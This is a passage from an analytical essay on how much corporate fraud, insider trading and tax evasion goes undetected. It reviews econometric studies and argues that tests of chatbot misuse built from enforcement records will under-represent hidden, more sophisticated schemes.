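### Arthur Andersen's collapse as a natural experiment

To estimate that number, researchers need a group of companies in which nearly all fraud came to light. Dyck, Morse and Zingales, economists who had studied who exposes corporate fraud, found such a group in the clients of Arthur Andersen. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed companies in the United States, including Enron, the energy company whose accounting scandal broke in October 2001. When Andersen collapsed, all its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists and short sellers were also searching these companies for similar frauds.

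The calculation starts from an identity:

Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) ÷ Pr(caught given fraud)

The share of companies that commit fraud, whether or not anyone finds out, equals the share that commit fraud and get caught divided by the detection probability, which Dyck and colleagues call the detection likelihood. If 3 percent of companies commit fraud and get caught, and the detection probability is one third, then 9 percent of companies commit fraud. Public records supply the share that commit fraud and get caught, but nobody can observe the detection probability directly.

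Dyck and colleagues get round this by writing the identity once for former Andersen clients and once for all other companies, then dividing one by the other. They make two assumptions:

- Before the collapse, fraud was equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies, so the two fraud rates cancel.
- After the collapse, the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, so their detection probability is 1.

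This leaves a ratio of two numbers that anyone can look up:

Pr(caught given fraud) = caught rate among other companies ÷ caught rate among former Andersen clients

The sample consisted of 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. Dyck and colleagues counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Hardly anyone had foreseen Andersen's collapse, so the prospect of extra scrutiny could not have deterred companies from committing these frauds.

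They ran the comparison with four measures of misconduct. The totals and ratios they report imply the counts in this table:

| Measure | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors helped expose | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Restatements (corrections to published accounts), excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
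| Securities-fraud lawsuits of all kinds | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting enforcement releases | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

Much of the spread probably comes from the method, rather than from the frauds in the bottom row being easier to detect. New auditors are good at finding false accounts, so for the top two rows it is reasonable to assume they found nearly everything. Securities lawsuits also cover matters that an auditor would be unlikely to discover. For example, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for not disclosing that much of its revenue depended on fixing prices with its rival Christie's. The SEC's releases appear only if the agency decides to act. It issued about 54 a year between 2001 and 2014, while shareholders filed about 220 lawsuits a year. On these two measures, some misconduct must have stayed hidden even at the former Andersen clients,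 so their caught rate is too low, and dividing by it makes the detection probability look too high.

Dyck and colleagues therefore base their best estimate on the top two rows combined, which give a detection probability of 0.33 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45). All four measures together give 0.38.

Between 1998 and 2005, an average of 3.4 percent of large companies a year were engaged in misconduct that later led to a securities-fraud lawsuit. Dividing by 0.33, as the identity requires, gives about 10 percent, with an interval from 7 to 14 percent. This is the share of companies with a fraud under way in a given year, so a three-year fraud counts three times. As in their earlier study, the fraud is only alleged. The same division gives 8 percent for the kind of misconduct that leads to an SEC release, and 41 percent for accounting violations, many of which may be fairly minor.

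### How firm is the 10 percent?

Dyck and colleagues present 10 percent as a lower bound. If the scrutiny after the collapse exposed only 80 percent of the fraud at former Andersen clients, the true detection probability would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.26, and 13 percent of companies would be committing fraud. The scrutiny probably did miss some fraud, because about a quarter of the clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to a new firm and may have been slow to expose old mistakes. The Enron scandal also made people more watchful of companies that had never used Andersen. That would have raised the caught rate among those companies above its normal level, which would also lead the study to understate how much fraud usually stays hidden.

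The lower bound holds only if Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies. If they had committed one and a half times as much fraud, the true detection probability would be 0.5 and the prevalence about 7 percent. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, not of bad auditing, and the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the verdict. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups for 1998 to 2000 on eight measures and found no sign of more fraud among Andersen's clients. Comparing known frauds is inconclusive, because a lax auditor's clients might cheat more and get caught less. Two scores that estimate the likelihood of manipulation from a company's accounts are more convincing, and Andersen's clients did no worse than others on them. The gap in caught fraud also disappeared in 2004 to 2006, after the special attention had faded, and it probably would have persisted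 if these companies were unusually dishonest.

A harder problem is that a nervous new auditor may insist on correcting accounts that a calmer one would have accepted. The extra restatements would then partly reflect stricter judgement, much as the extra juvenile cases in community B may have reflected extra officers. This matters because restatements account for 168 of the 189 events behind the detection probability of 0.33. Using the probability for securities lawsuits, 0.47, would lower the estimated prevalence of securities fraud from 10 percent to about 7 percent. Dyck and colleagues reasonably avoid this because they think 0.47 is too high, but their estimate for securities fraud still relies on a detection probability drawn mostly from accounting corrections, which are a different kind of misconduct.

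Other methods give a wide range of estimates. Dyck and colleagues cite a survey in which 169 finance chiefs estimated that 18 percent of firms misrepresent their performance, and statistical models that estimate accounting fraud or manipulation at 10 to 18 percent of firms. A model by Zakolyukina implies that 73 percent of chief executives manipulate their accounts, with a detection probability of 0.06. These figures range from flattering accounting to outright fraud, so they don't confirm the 10 percent. Researchers have also estimated hidden offending in other ways. Patel and Putniņš did so for insider trading, tax authorities use random audits, and statisticians measure the overlap between separate lists of cases, a method called capture-recapture. None of the estimates for corporate accounts that Dyck and colleagues review suggests that most misconduct gets caught.

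### What companies record but don't publish

Companies know about a good deal of misconduct that the public never learns of. Large companies investigate reports from their own staff and keep the results confidential. Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School obtained such records from three multinational companies for *The Frequency of Corporate Misconduct* (2019) and found more than two confirmed cases per company per week.

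Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week* describes three companies with an average of about 96,000 employees. In 2017 they confirmed an average of 128 cases of misconduct per company: 18 of bribery, 16 of accounting or reporting fraud, and 94 of other kinds, such as environmental violations and abuses of workers' rights. None of the three companies appeared that year in Justice Department or SEC records, or in data on securities-fraud lawsuits. Violation Tracker, the broadest public database, listed an average of two violations per company, or one for every 64 in the companies' own files.

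The three companies that agreed to share their files were not a random sample, so Soltes checked the result against data from NAVEX, which runs employee misconduct hotlines at 5,779 firms. Those firms received 1.4 reports per 100 employees, equivalent to 1,344 a year at a firm with 96,000 staff. About 18.5 percent of the reports concerned corporate misconduct, and investigators confirmed about half of all reports, which gives 124 confirmed cases of corporate misconduct a year. This supports the original figure of 128, but the method is too rough to expect such close agreement. The hotline figure excludes cases that employees took straight to a manager, and it is accurate only if investigators confirm allegations of fraud as often as other complaints. Both figures also omit misconduct that no colleague noticed or reported.

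The ratio of 64 to 1 doesn't mean that regulators miss 63 out of every 64 major crimes, because many of the cases that companies log are much less serious than the ones regulators pursue. A buyer who accepts a weekend trip from a supplier and a company that pays off a minister would each count as one case of bribery. The two sources may also count cases differently. A single SEC action can cover hundreds of false entries over several years, while a company might log several separate incidents in the same period.

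But seriousness probably can't explain the whole gap. Without the 94 other cases, 34 cases of bribery and fraud per company remain, and none of the three companies appeared in the federal enforcement records for that year. According to Soltes, a public company has a 0.5 percent chance each year of a criminal sanction from the Justice Department and a 1.1 percent chance of an SEC action over its accounts. Some of those 34 cases may well have been trivial, but it would be surprising if nearly all were.

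If the objection is right that internal cases are smaller and more routine than prosecuted ones, tests built from enforcement records will miss these smaller, routine cases. That matters because an employee who wants to hide a kickback is at least as plausible a chatbot user as a chief executive planning a fraud on the scale of Enron's.

### How many cases are missing, and how different they are

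Simple arithmetic shows how much the size of the dark figure matters compared with the character of the missing cases. Suppose that a fraction m of all offences is missing from the record. A model gives usable help with a share r of requests based on recorded offences and a share h of requests based on hidden ones. Its true assistance rate is (1 − m) × r + m × h. An evaluation that faithfully represents the record measures r, so its error is:

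error = r − true rate = m × (r − h)

The error is zero when r equals h, however large m is. Suppose instead that the model helps with 10 percent of the recorded kind and 40 percent of the hidden kind. If two thirds of offences are missing, as Dyck and colleagues estimate, the true assistance rate is 30 percent and the evaluation understates it by 20 percentage points. If 126 out of 128 are missing, as in Soltes's comparison, the evaluation understates it by between 29 and 30 points. These two estimates of the dark figure are very far apart, but moving from the first to the second increases the error by only about half. Once most offences are missing, m can't rise much further, and the size of the error depends mainly on the difference between r and h.

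There is much less evidence on how unrecorded misconduct differs from recorded misconduct. Ennis found that many crimes were missing from police statistics, but in roughly the same mix as the recorded ones, so omitting them would barely change the mix. But that survey covered only crimes whose victims knew about them, and it compared only broad categories. Bribery can make up the same share of recorded and unrecorded frauds even if the unrecorded bribes are much better disguised.

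The chance that corporate fraud is detected may depend on company size. When Dyck and colleagues repeated their analysis for companies with less than $750 million in assets, the detection probability for securities lawsuits was 0.29, compared with 0.47 for large companies. They suggest that lawyers have less reason to sue when there is less money to win. An archive of securities lawsuits should then contain too few frauds at small companies. But the other two measures available for small companies gave them higher detection probabilities than large ones, with 0.64 against 0.52 for SEC releases and 0.42 against 0.34 for restatements, so the bias may depend on which archive an evaluator uses.

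Dyck and colleagues use earlier estimates that a detected fraud costs a company about 25 percent of its market value and an undetected one about 11 percent. This gap is weak evidence that undetected frauds are less serious, because the loss from a detected fraud comes almost entirely from damage to the company's reputation once the public finds out.

Some differences between hidden and recorded cases will hardly affect a model's answers. For example, a request for help falsifying a company's accounts need not mention the company's size, and a model that refuses the request for a large company will probably refuse it for a small one. The offender's skill is more likely to matter, because someone who can disguise a scheme as ordinary business may also be able to disguise a request for help as an ordinary question.

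## Are the schemes that get caught clumsier than the rest?

A scheme may be clumsy because it leaves conspicuous traces or because the offender takes few precautions. These often go together, but a careful insider may happen to buy shares on a day when rumours move the price, and a careless one may escape because nobody is checking. There is fairly good evidence that offences with more visible traces are more likely to get caught, but much weaker evidence that caught offenders are careless.

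Nobody has a list of uncaught offenders to compare with the caught ones. Economists have worked around this with statistics and by studying people who came to light in an unusual way, such as through a tax amnesty or a colleague's tip.

### Estimating offences and detection together

*Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein, 1990) set out the standard statistical method. The researcher estimates two equations at once, one for the chance that someone breaks the rules and another for the chance that a violation gets caught.

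Patel and Putniņš (2021), in *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?*, used this method to study illegal trading before company announcements. For each announcement, V is the probability that someone traded illegally beforehand. D is the probability that the authorities detected and prosecuted the trading, if there was any. Each depends on characteristics of the announcement, x₁ and x₂, through an S-shaped logistic curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1:

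V = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β₁x₁))

D = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β₂x₂))

The weights β₁ and β₂ measure how much each characteristic matters. A prosecution happens with probability V × D. The absence of a prosecution has probability 1 − V × D, which covers both honest announcements and undetected crimes. The researchers choose the weights that make the actual pattern of prosecutions most likely, which means maximising

log L = Σ log(V × D) over prosecuted announcements + Σ log(1 − V × D) over all others

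The data therefore have to include every announcement that led to no prosecution, even though nobody knows which of those were clean.

The more familiar correction for selection bias, named after the economist James Heckman, does not work here. Suppose a researcher wants to know what wages people could earn, but sees wages only for people who have jobs. The researcher still knows who is out of work, and perhaps their age and education, so can first model who has a job and then adjust the wage estimates. With insider trading, the missing cases are mixed in with the honest announcements and look the same. The researcher cannot first model which cases are missing, and so has to estimate both equations together.

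The data show only the product of V and D, which would stay the same if every V were doubled and every D halved. To separate the two, Patel and Putniņš use characteristics that should affect only one of them. The value of the information should affect the decision to trade. The number of prosecutions in the following year should affect only detection, because an insider can't know it in advance. They also treat the regulator's budget, and unusual price and volume movements just before the announcement, as affecting only detection.

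Such variables are less informative than they seem. Suppose the prosecution rate rises from 1 to 2 percent of announcements when the regulator's budget goes up. The detection rate has then doubled, but it may have risen from 5 to 10 percent, if insider trading precedes 20 percent of announcements, or from 25 to 50 percent, if it precedes only 4 percent. The shape of the logistic curve distinguishes the two cases. A further budget increase of the same size would raise the prosecution rate to 3.8 percent in the first case but only to 3.0 percent in the second, because the curve flattens as detection approaches certainty.

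Patel and Putniņš write that one suitable variable is enough to identify the model without assumptions about the distribution. That seems right for estimating what makes detection more or less likely, but too strong for estimating the overall level of detection, which still depends on the distribution assumed.

Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, used a more intuitive way to separate evasion from detection, comparing examiners at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) who had each been assigned many returns. If two examiners get similar returns and one finds twice as much evasion, the difference must come from the examiners. Feinstein estimated separate effects for 43 examiners in each of two years, and found that differences in detection explained at least as much of the variation in detected evasion as differences between taxpayers did.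 The average examiner found about half of the evasion, though Feinstein warned that this absolute rate was uncertain for the same statistical reason.

### Insider trading before mergers and earnings announcements

Patel and Putniņš collected all US insider-trading cases that the SEC and the Department of Justice filed between 2000 and 2017. They kept the cases involving mergers and quarterly earnings, about 70 percent of the total, which left 453 prosecuted announcements from 1996 to 2016. The first four rows below give their main results with 95 percent confidence intervals. The last row is the product of the two estimates.

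| | Mergers | Earnings announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Announcements in the data | 6,712 | 162,677 |
| Followed by a prosecution | 365 (5.4%) | 88 (0.05%) |
| Estimated share with insider trading | 19.8% (16.2 to 22.8) | 5.1% (3.1 to 8.9) |
| Estimated detection probability | 13.8% (12.0 to 15.8) | 14.3% (11.1 to 16.6) |
| Prosecution rate that the estimates imply | 2.7% | 0.7% |

Insiders therefore traded illegally before about one in five mergers and one in 20 earnings announcements, and the authorities prosecuted roughly 15 percent of this trading. These figures are from the December 2021 version of the paper. The same researchers' March 2021 summary, Duke University's *How Much Insider Trading Happens in Stock Markets?*, has the same main figures.

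The last row should roughly match the actual prosecution rate, but for mergers it is half that rate. If insiders did trade before one in five mergers, the 365 prosecutions imply a detection probability of about 28 percent rather than 14.

For earnings announcements, the implied prosecution rate is about 13 times the actual rate. Patel and Putniņš call the two rates close because both are below 1 percent, but there was only one prosecution per 1,849 announcements. If insider trading preceded one in 20 announcements, there were more than 8,000 such cases, and the authorities prosecuted about 1 percent of them. If they prosecuted 14 percent, insider trading preceded only about one announcement in 260. Multiplying the two averages need not give the exact prosecution rate, but a factor of 13 is hard to explain that way.

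One possible cause is how the researchers drew their samples. To save computing time, they estimated the model on samples in which one announcement in ten had led to a prosecution, and their printed formula has no weights to correct for this. The merger estimate is more trustworthy because its samples are much closer to the real proportions.

The discrepancy affects which scheme types the record appears to overrepresent. Mergers account for 81 percent of the 453 prosecuted announcements. If the two nearly equal detection probabilities are right, mergers also account for about 81 percent of all announcements with insider trading. If the two prevalence estimates are right, that share is only 14 percent. Both answers follow from the study's estimates, so an evaluator can't use the study to determine whether insider trading before mergers already gets too much attention.

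### What makes detection more likely

The results on what drives detection depend less on the exact level. For mergers, prosecution was more likely when the share price and trading volume had moved abnormally just before the news. For earnings announcements, it was more likely when volume had been abnormal. This finding is plausible because regulators use software to look for such movements, and it is the best statistical support for the idea that the insiders who get caught are the conspicuous ones.

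But conspicuous trading need not mean a clumsy trader. Patel and Putniņš assume that insiders can't control or easily predict the full pattern of prices and volume before an announcement, since it also depends on everyone else. To the extent that this is true, abnormal trading reflects an insider's bad luck more than a lack of skill. But the assumption fails to the extent that insiders' own trades cause the abnormal volume, because the variable is then partly a result of the crime, and some of what the model attributes to better detection would reflect the presence of insider trading. This effect is probably not negligible. *Chasing Private Information* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2017) found that prosecuted insiders accounted for more than 10 percent of the volume in a company's shares on the days they traded, and more than 30 percent of the volume in its options.

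Patel and Putniņš's validation test of their model is also ambiguous. They divided mergers into those with an above-median and a below-median estimated probability of insider trading. In the five days before the news, share prices rose by 2.8 percent in the above-median group and 4.6 percent in the below-median group. Perhaps a lot of insider trading has little effect on prices, or perhaps the model picks the wrong mergers. Patel and Putniņš point out that the companies in the above-median group were smaller and the information about them more valuable, which fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

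Detection also depends on factors that have little to do with the offender. Between 1996 and 2007, the estimated detection probability for mergers rose from 5 to 30 percent, while the SEC's budget per listed company rose from $30,000 to $150,000. Detection then fell to about 10 percent during the financial crisis. Changes in traders' skill are unlikely to explain both the sixfold rise by 2007 and the sudden fall in 2008. After the SEC began to pay whistleblowers in 2010, the detection probability for earnings announcements roughly tripled.

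The word "detection" is also slightly misleading, because the estimate combines noticing an offence with prosecuting it. From 2003 the SEC opened between 776 and 980 informal inquiries a year, compared with about 50 insider-trading prosecutions. Many of those inquiries presumably concerned lawful trades. Others must have concerned real offences that the SEC noticed but could not prove, so some cases are missing because the evidence was weak rather than because the offence was well concealed.

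Detection rates also differ widely between offences. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, in a 2014 study that Patel and Putniņš cite, estimated that regulators in the United States and Canada detect and prosecute only one in 300 cases of closing-price manipulation, in which a trader distorts a share's last price of the day. If that and the merger estimate are both right, insider trading before a merger is about 40 times more likely to enter the record than closing-price manipulation. This gap could exist even if manipulators are no more skilful than insider traders, because a merger announcement gives investigators a date and a reason to check who had been buying, while a slightly wrong closing price may give them no reason to look.

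### Opposite conclusions from prosecuted trades

Researchers who study how insiders behave usually have to rely on prosecuted cases, and their results conflict on how insider trading affects liquidity, the ease of trading a share without moving its price. In standard theory, insider trading makes a share less liquid because dealers who suspect that someone knows more than they do protect themselves by widening the bid–ask spread, the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell.

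Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found the reverse, with narrower spreads and more liquid shares on days when insiders traded. They collected 5,058 trades in 615 companies from 453 SEC cases (Patel and Putniņš also have 453, but they count announcements, not lawsuits). They compared the days of the insiders' trades with the period 21 to 35 trading days earlier, and adjusted for movements at similar companies. The published version of *Chasing Private Information* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2019) reports the same pattern.

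Ahern (2020), in *Do Proxies for Informed Trading Measure Informed Trading?*, also used illegal insider trades but separated them by how long the information stayed valuable. When the information was short-lived, two measures of illiquidity reliably predicted insider trading, as the theory implies: the effective spread, which is what traders actually pay, and the imbalance between buying and selling orders. When insiders had more time, they chose moments when trading was easy, and no standard measure was reliable.

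Timing could explain much of the disagreement, but not all of it. If insiders wait for a liquid day to trade, insider trading will look like a cause of liquidity. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta also looked at insiders who had little time to wait, because they received the information within three trading days of its publication. Shares were also more liquid when these insiders traded, though the difference was almost entirely at small companies.

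Patel and Putniņš attribute the conflict to selection bias. If the authorities tend to notice trades that follow a big rise in the share price, prosecuted insiders will appear to move prices a lot, even if most insiders do not. This is a good reason to distrust either result as a description of all insider trading. It explains the conflict less convincingly, because both sides studied prosecuted trades, and a shared bias should push their results in the same direction.

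Kacperczyk and Pagnotta anticipated the objection. They compared cases that began with a whistleblower's tip to other cases, reasoning that a tip does not depend on unusual prices or volume, and found no significant difference in how the market behaved. According to the abstract of their paper, *Chasing private information*, evidence on the involvement of the brokers' body FINRA addresses the same concern. These tests reduce the worry that surveillance software created the result, but they can't show how insiders behave when no software flags them and nobody reports them.

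In the 2017 version, market signals were less informative about insider trading when the trader had more expertise, which more directly supports the idea that the offenders who get caught are clumsier. Experts should therefore escape more often where the authorities rely on those signals. This effect was measured in experts who were caught, so those who weren't may be even harder to spot.

### Careful insiders who got caught anyway

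Many prosecuted insiders took precautions. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's *Becker Meets Kyle* (2019) covers more than 5,000 trades in 840 companies. Most of the insiders had spread out their trading, as economic theory predicts for a rational trader who doesn't want to move the price, but about 20 percent had not. Those who faced a greater risk of heavy penalties traded more cautiously. Insiders in general became more cautious after the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 strengthened enforcement, and bolder after a court ruling in 2014 narrowed the law.

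So the record includes careful offenders as well as careless ones, but this does not show that uncaught offenders are no more careful. If 80 percent of prosecuted insiders are careful, the share among insiders who were not prosecuted may be 80 percent or 99 percent.

Kacperczyk and Pagnotta argue that the insiders whom whistleblowers exposed were probably more sophisticated than the others in the enforcement record, because the authorities had failed to spot their trades. These insiders also cut the size of their trades more sharply when enforcement became tougher. If they are right, whistleblowers added a more careful group of offenders to the record. This reading also fits Dyck and colleagues' finding that employees expose many corporate frauds that outsiders miss.

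Some suspicious trading also seems to escape every existing route of detection. *Insider Trading* (2024), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, quotes a study's claim that one of the most common classes of insider trading went unnoticed for more than thirty years. Executives and directors had disclosed the trades as the law requires, but in ways that discouraged investigators from looking closely. The study puts the overvalued shares sold this way at more than $100 billion a year. The trades look suspicious as a group, but that doesn't prove that any one of them was illegal. If even part of the claim is right, a whole type of scheme was missing from the enforcement record even though the evidence was in public filings.

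Employees below the top level may be another overlooked group. Alpha Architect's *Insider trading by executives below the top* summarises a 2026 study by Hvide and Nielsen, which found that executives below the top level earned abnormal returns of about 2.5 percent over six months when they bought their own company's shares. Fewer people may be watching these executives, so they need not be better than a chief executive at hiding what they do.

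### What random tax audits missed

Tax evasion allows a better test because a tax authority can audit people at random. Random audits give a representative sample of everyone who files a return, rather than only the suspicious taxpayers an auditor would see by waiting for tips, so they should remove selection bias.

It did not. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, studied random IRS audits of 105,167 taxpayers for the tax years 2006 to 2013, including 12,003 from the top 1 percent by reported income. Auditors found that people had failed to report 4 percent of all income. The rate was between 4 and 5 percent for most income groups, but less than 1 percent for the top 0.01 percent. Taken at face value, the richest Americans were unusually honest. (The study counts honest mistakes as evasion too, so not all of this is crime.)

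Guyton and colleagues checked this against evasion uncovered in other ways. One source was a set of taxpayers who disclosed hidden foreign assets during special enforcement programmes between 2009 and 2012. The richest taxpayers were heavily overrepresented in this group. Some of the group had also been audited, and the auditors had rarely found the offshore evasion, even when it was happening at the time.

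The other source concerned pass-through businesses, whose profits count as their owners' personal income. Auditors examining an owner's tax return usually did not examine the business itself, particularly if it was complex. As a result, up to half of the taxable income of the very highest earners was not comprehensively checked. When the IRS randomly audited one common type of these businesses in a smaller programme, it found they had under-reported about 20 percent of their net income. That was five times the under-reporting that the personal audits had found in pass-through income.

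Even when cases are selected at random, the detection method affects which schemes are found. The personal audits worked well for simple evasion, such as undeclared self-employment income, but missed schemes that required specialist staff or information from abroad to detect.

Guyton and colleagues also offer a theory of why better-hidden evasion should be concentrated among the rich. Suppose someone can pay a fixed cost F to lower the chance of getting caught from p to q, and would lose L if caught. For a person who weighs gains and losses evenly, paying is worthwhile when

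(p − q) × L > F

If concealment costs $50,000 and lowers the chance of getting caught by 20 percentage points, it is worth buying only for someone who would lose more than $250,000 if caught. An evader with $2 million at stake will therefore pay for it, while one with $20,000 at stake won't. The rich are also audited more often, which makes protection against audits more valuable to them. On this account, caught and uncaught evaders differ more in money than in talent, since the rich can hire people with the skills they lack.

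Evidence from Scandinavia supports the same conclusion. In *Tax Evasion and Inequality*, Alstadsaeter, Johannesen and Zucman combined random audits with tax amnesties and leaked files from offshore financial institutions, which they matched to wealth records. People evaded 3 percent of their taxes on average, but those in the top 0.01 percent by wealth evaded 25 to 30 percent. A leak is also a biased sample, since it covers only clients of the institution it came from, but it does not depend on what an auditor knows how to look for.

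### The dispute over the size of the gap

Economists have disputed how much the audits missed. In an earlier version of *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2021) estimated that counting sophisticated evasion raised the unreported income of the top 1 percent by half. Gerald Auten and David Splinter replied that the choice of methods biased this estimate upwards. Reck, Risch and Zucman (2021), three members of the original team, answered them in *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter*.

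The IRS uses a method called detection-controlled estimation to estimate what all taxpayers would owe if the most thorough auditors examined them. Those auditors find about three times as much unreported income as average ones. The adjustment accounts for between half and two thirds of the official estimate of tax lost to individuals' under-reporting. Researchers can multiply what auditors found to get a total for the whole population, but it is harder to work out who owes the missing money.

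Reck and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which one auditor in ten finds all evasion and the other nine find 20 percent of it. Together they find 28 percent, so multiplying detected evasion by about 3.6 gives the right total for the population. That multiplier is wrong for every individual, because it should be 1 for a taxpayer who had a thorough auditor and 5 for anyone else. Auten and Splinter stressed that people with large amounts of detected evasion probably had thorough auditors, so the uniform multiplier exaggerates what they owe. Reck and colleagues replied that it also understates what everyone else owes, and that some of those people belong at the top of the income distribution too.

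Auten and Splinter proposed multipliers that fall from 8 for people with little detected evasion to 1 for those with the most. When Reck and colleagues tried these on their own data, estimated evasion by the top 1 percent fell. They conceded that the uniform method may overstate evasion at the very top, but objected that Auten and Splinter had no empirical basis for their numbers. Both sides have a point, and the data can't be used to settle the disagreement because the researchers could not see which auditor had handled each return.

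The 2025 version gives a more cautious estimate. In the personal audits alone, the top 1 percent of earners account for 11.4 percent of unreported income. Adding offshore and pass-through evasion raises this share by 9 to 33 percentage points, depending on the assumptions, so even the smallest increase nearly doubles it.

According to Reck and colleagues, Auten and Splinter did not dispute the finding that matters for selection bias, which is that random audits miss a substantial amount of evasion at the top and that offshore accounts and pass-through businesses are important parts of it. The dispute also shows that detection-controlled estimation can correct only for evasion that at least some auditors find. If even the best auditors find no offshore accounts, the method multiplies zero and the estimate is still zero. Similarly, Patel and Putniņš can estimate how many more insider trading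 cases there are like the ones in court, but their model has no data on types of scheme that have never led to a prosecution.

### Offenders who keep going

Criminologists have had a similar argument about burglars. For *Burglars on the Job* (1994), Richard Wright and Scott Decker interviewed 105 active burglars in St. Louis, whom they found through street contacts instead of prisons. One reason to recruit this way is the suspicion that burglars in prison are the unsuccessful ones. Heith Copes and colleagues have since questioned whether active and imprisoned offenders give very different accounts of their crimes.

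Repeat offending might explain why the two groups of burglars are similar. If each offence carries a probability q of arrest, the chance of at least one arrest in n offences is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. A burglar who runs a 2 percent risk each time has an 87 percent chance of arrest after a hundred burglaries. Most persistent burglars will therefore be arrested eventually, and the active burglars and the prisoners may be the same people in different years. This reassuring result applies poorly to one-off financial crimes, because an executive who trades illegally once, before a merger, may never enter the record.

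Enforcement and court records can over-represent frauds that were good enough to last, rather than clumsy ones. Suppose a fraud has a 5 percent chance of discovery each year. One that lasts a single year has a 5 percent chance of entering the record, while one that could run for ten years has about a 40 percent chance.

A Ponzi scheme pays earlier investors with money from later ones, so it is likely to collapse and be exposed when new money runs out, however well it is hidden. The record therefore probably includes most of the large ones. Allen Stanford, a Texan financier, ran a Ponzi scheme that sold investors about $7 billion of certificates of deposit from a bank in Antigua. SEC examiners suspected a fraud as early as 1997, but the SEC did not sue until 2009.

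Enforcers' preference for big cases also counts against the stereotype that the schemes they catch are clumsy. In Patel and Putniņš's raw data, the target company's share price rose 27.8 percent on the announcement day in mergers that led to an insider-trading prosecution, compared with 15.9 percent in other mergers. Insiders prefer valuable information too, so this difference doesn't isolate prosecutors' preferences. And the record includes many small cases. In *Becker Meets Kyle*, prosecuted insiders made an average profit of $757,127, but half made less than about $44,000.

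### Where the claim holds

The description of caught schemes as "clumsy" fits tax evasion best. Auditors who examined a random sample of taxpayers found the simple schemes and missed many of the elaborate ones, and evidence from amnesties, business audits and leaks suggests the same pattern. Even here, "simple" or "cheap" would be a better word, because the caught and uncaught schemes differ largely in whether the evader paid for complexity.

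The claim that caught schemes are clumsier is probably half right for insider trading. The authorities seem more likely to prosecute when a trade coincides with unusual market movements, and expert traders seem to leave fainter signals. But many prosecuted insiders were careful, and changes in budgets and whistleblower rewards have affected detection rates more than any plausible change in traders' skill. The large Ponzi schemes that get caught may well be as skilful as those that don't. None of these studies tests the claim for bribery or money laundering, so an evaluator who assumes that recorded bribes were hidden less well than the rest is guessing.

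Offshore evasion is a separate scheme type, so an evaluator can add it to a test once someone notices that it is missing. A lack of quiet insider trading cases is harder to notice, because a list of scheme types will already have an entry for insider trading, and that entry will look complete even if every case under it is conspicuous.

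## How do borders, enforcement priorities and delay shape the record?

An offence can be missing from the record because the offender lives beyond the authorities' reach, the agency no longer prioritises that kind of case, or the case is still going on. These reasons have little to do with how well the offence was hidden.

A small American case shows how much can be missing from the record. In December 2023, Wisdom Capital Management Group stated on an SEC form for investment advisers that it managed $10 million in private funds from an office on Wall Street. According to the SEC's *Wisdom Capital Management Group Ltd* (2026), the business that occupied the office knew nothing about it. The SEC sued in August 2024. Two years later the court entered a default judgment, which courts use when a defendant does not respond, with a penalty of about $1.15 million.

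This judgment concerns one false form, so an evaluator who found it would write a test item about a false form and miss the much larger scheme that prosecutors allege. The hedge-fund news service Opalesque (2026) reports that a grand jury indicted Guanhua Su, a Hong Kong resident, in November 2025. Su and others allegedly created at least ten shell companies, including Wisdom Capital, between February 2023 and March 2025. The law firm Simpson Thacher's *SEC Charges Six Firms Impersonating as Investment Advisers* (2026) describes the suspected purpose as a "ramp-and-dump", in which organisers drive up a share's price and sell to the people they have persuaded to buy. Investors allegedly lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

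### Why offenders abroad face fewer charges

American securities law applies to frauds that take place in the United States or have a substantial effect there. If the organisers, bank accounts and victims are all in other countries, the SEC has no case, however big the fraud. A foreign court may deal with it, but an evaluator who reads only American sources will miss it.

Even when it has jurisdiction, the SEC needs evidence. It can order a bank in New York to hand over account records, but for a bank abroad it usually has to ask the local regulator, which may take months to answer or find that local law forbids it to help.

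The SEC cannot use extradition, because it applies only to criminal charges and the SEC brings civil ones. The Justice Department can bring criminal charges, but many countries do not extradite their own citizens, and the United States has no extradition treaty with mainland China. Prosecutors who expect never to see a defendant in court have less reason to spend a year preparing the case.

Nobody seems to have measured how much these obstacles lower the detection probability. The nearest figures concern fake cryptocurrency investments, in which a stranger befriends the victim online and then recommends a worthless platform. Criminal groups in South-East Asia run much of this fraud. The FBI received 61,559 complaints about it in 2025, with losses of $7.23 billion (Stone, 2026, *Crypto Scam Statistics 2026*). That year, American state regulators had 215 investigations into such schemes and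 brought 83 enforcement actions over digital assets of every kind (Randall, 2026, *SEC and state regulators tighten grip on fraud in fiscal 2026*).

The ratio of any two of these numbers is not a detection probability, because one group can defraud thousands of people and federal prosecutors bring their own cases. But even at 100 complaints per group, there would have been more than 600 groups. Estimates that include unreported losses differ too much to help. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) gives $150 billion, while Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) puts scams at more than $500 billion a year.

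Many victims come forward, but their cases go no further. *Scams in the US are at a record high* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) describes a widower who lost $800,000 to a woman who turned out not to exist. He tried to report it to his local police and the FBI, but nothing came of it.

### What foreign schemes leave behind

When the SEC cannot reach the people behind a scheme, it can still act against whatever it can reach, and those actions leave a different kind of record.

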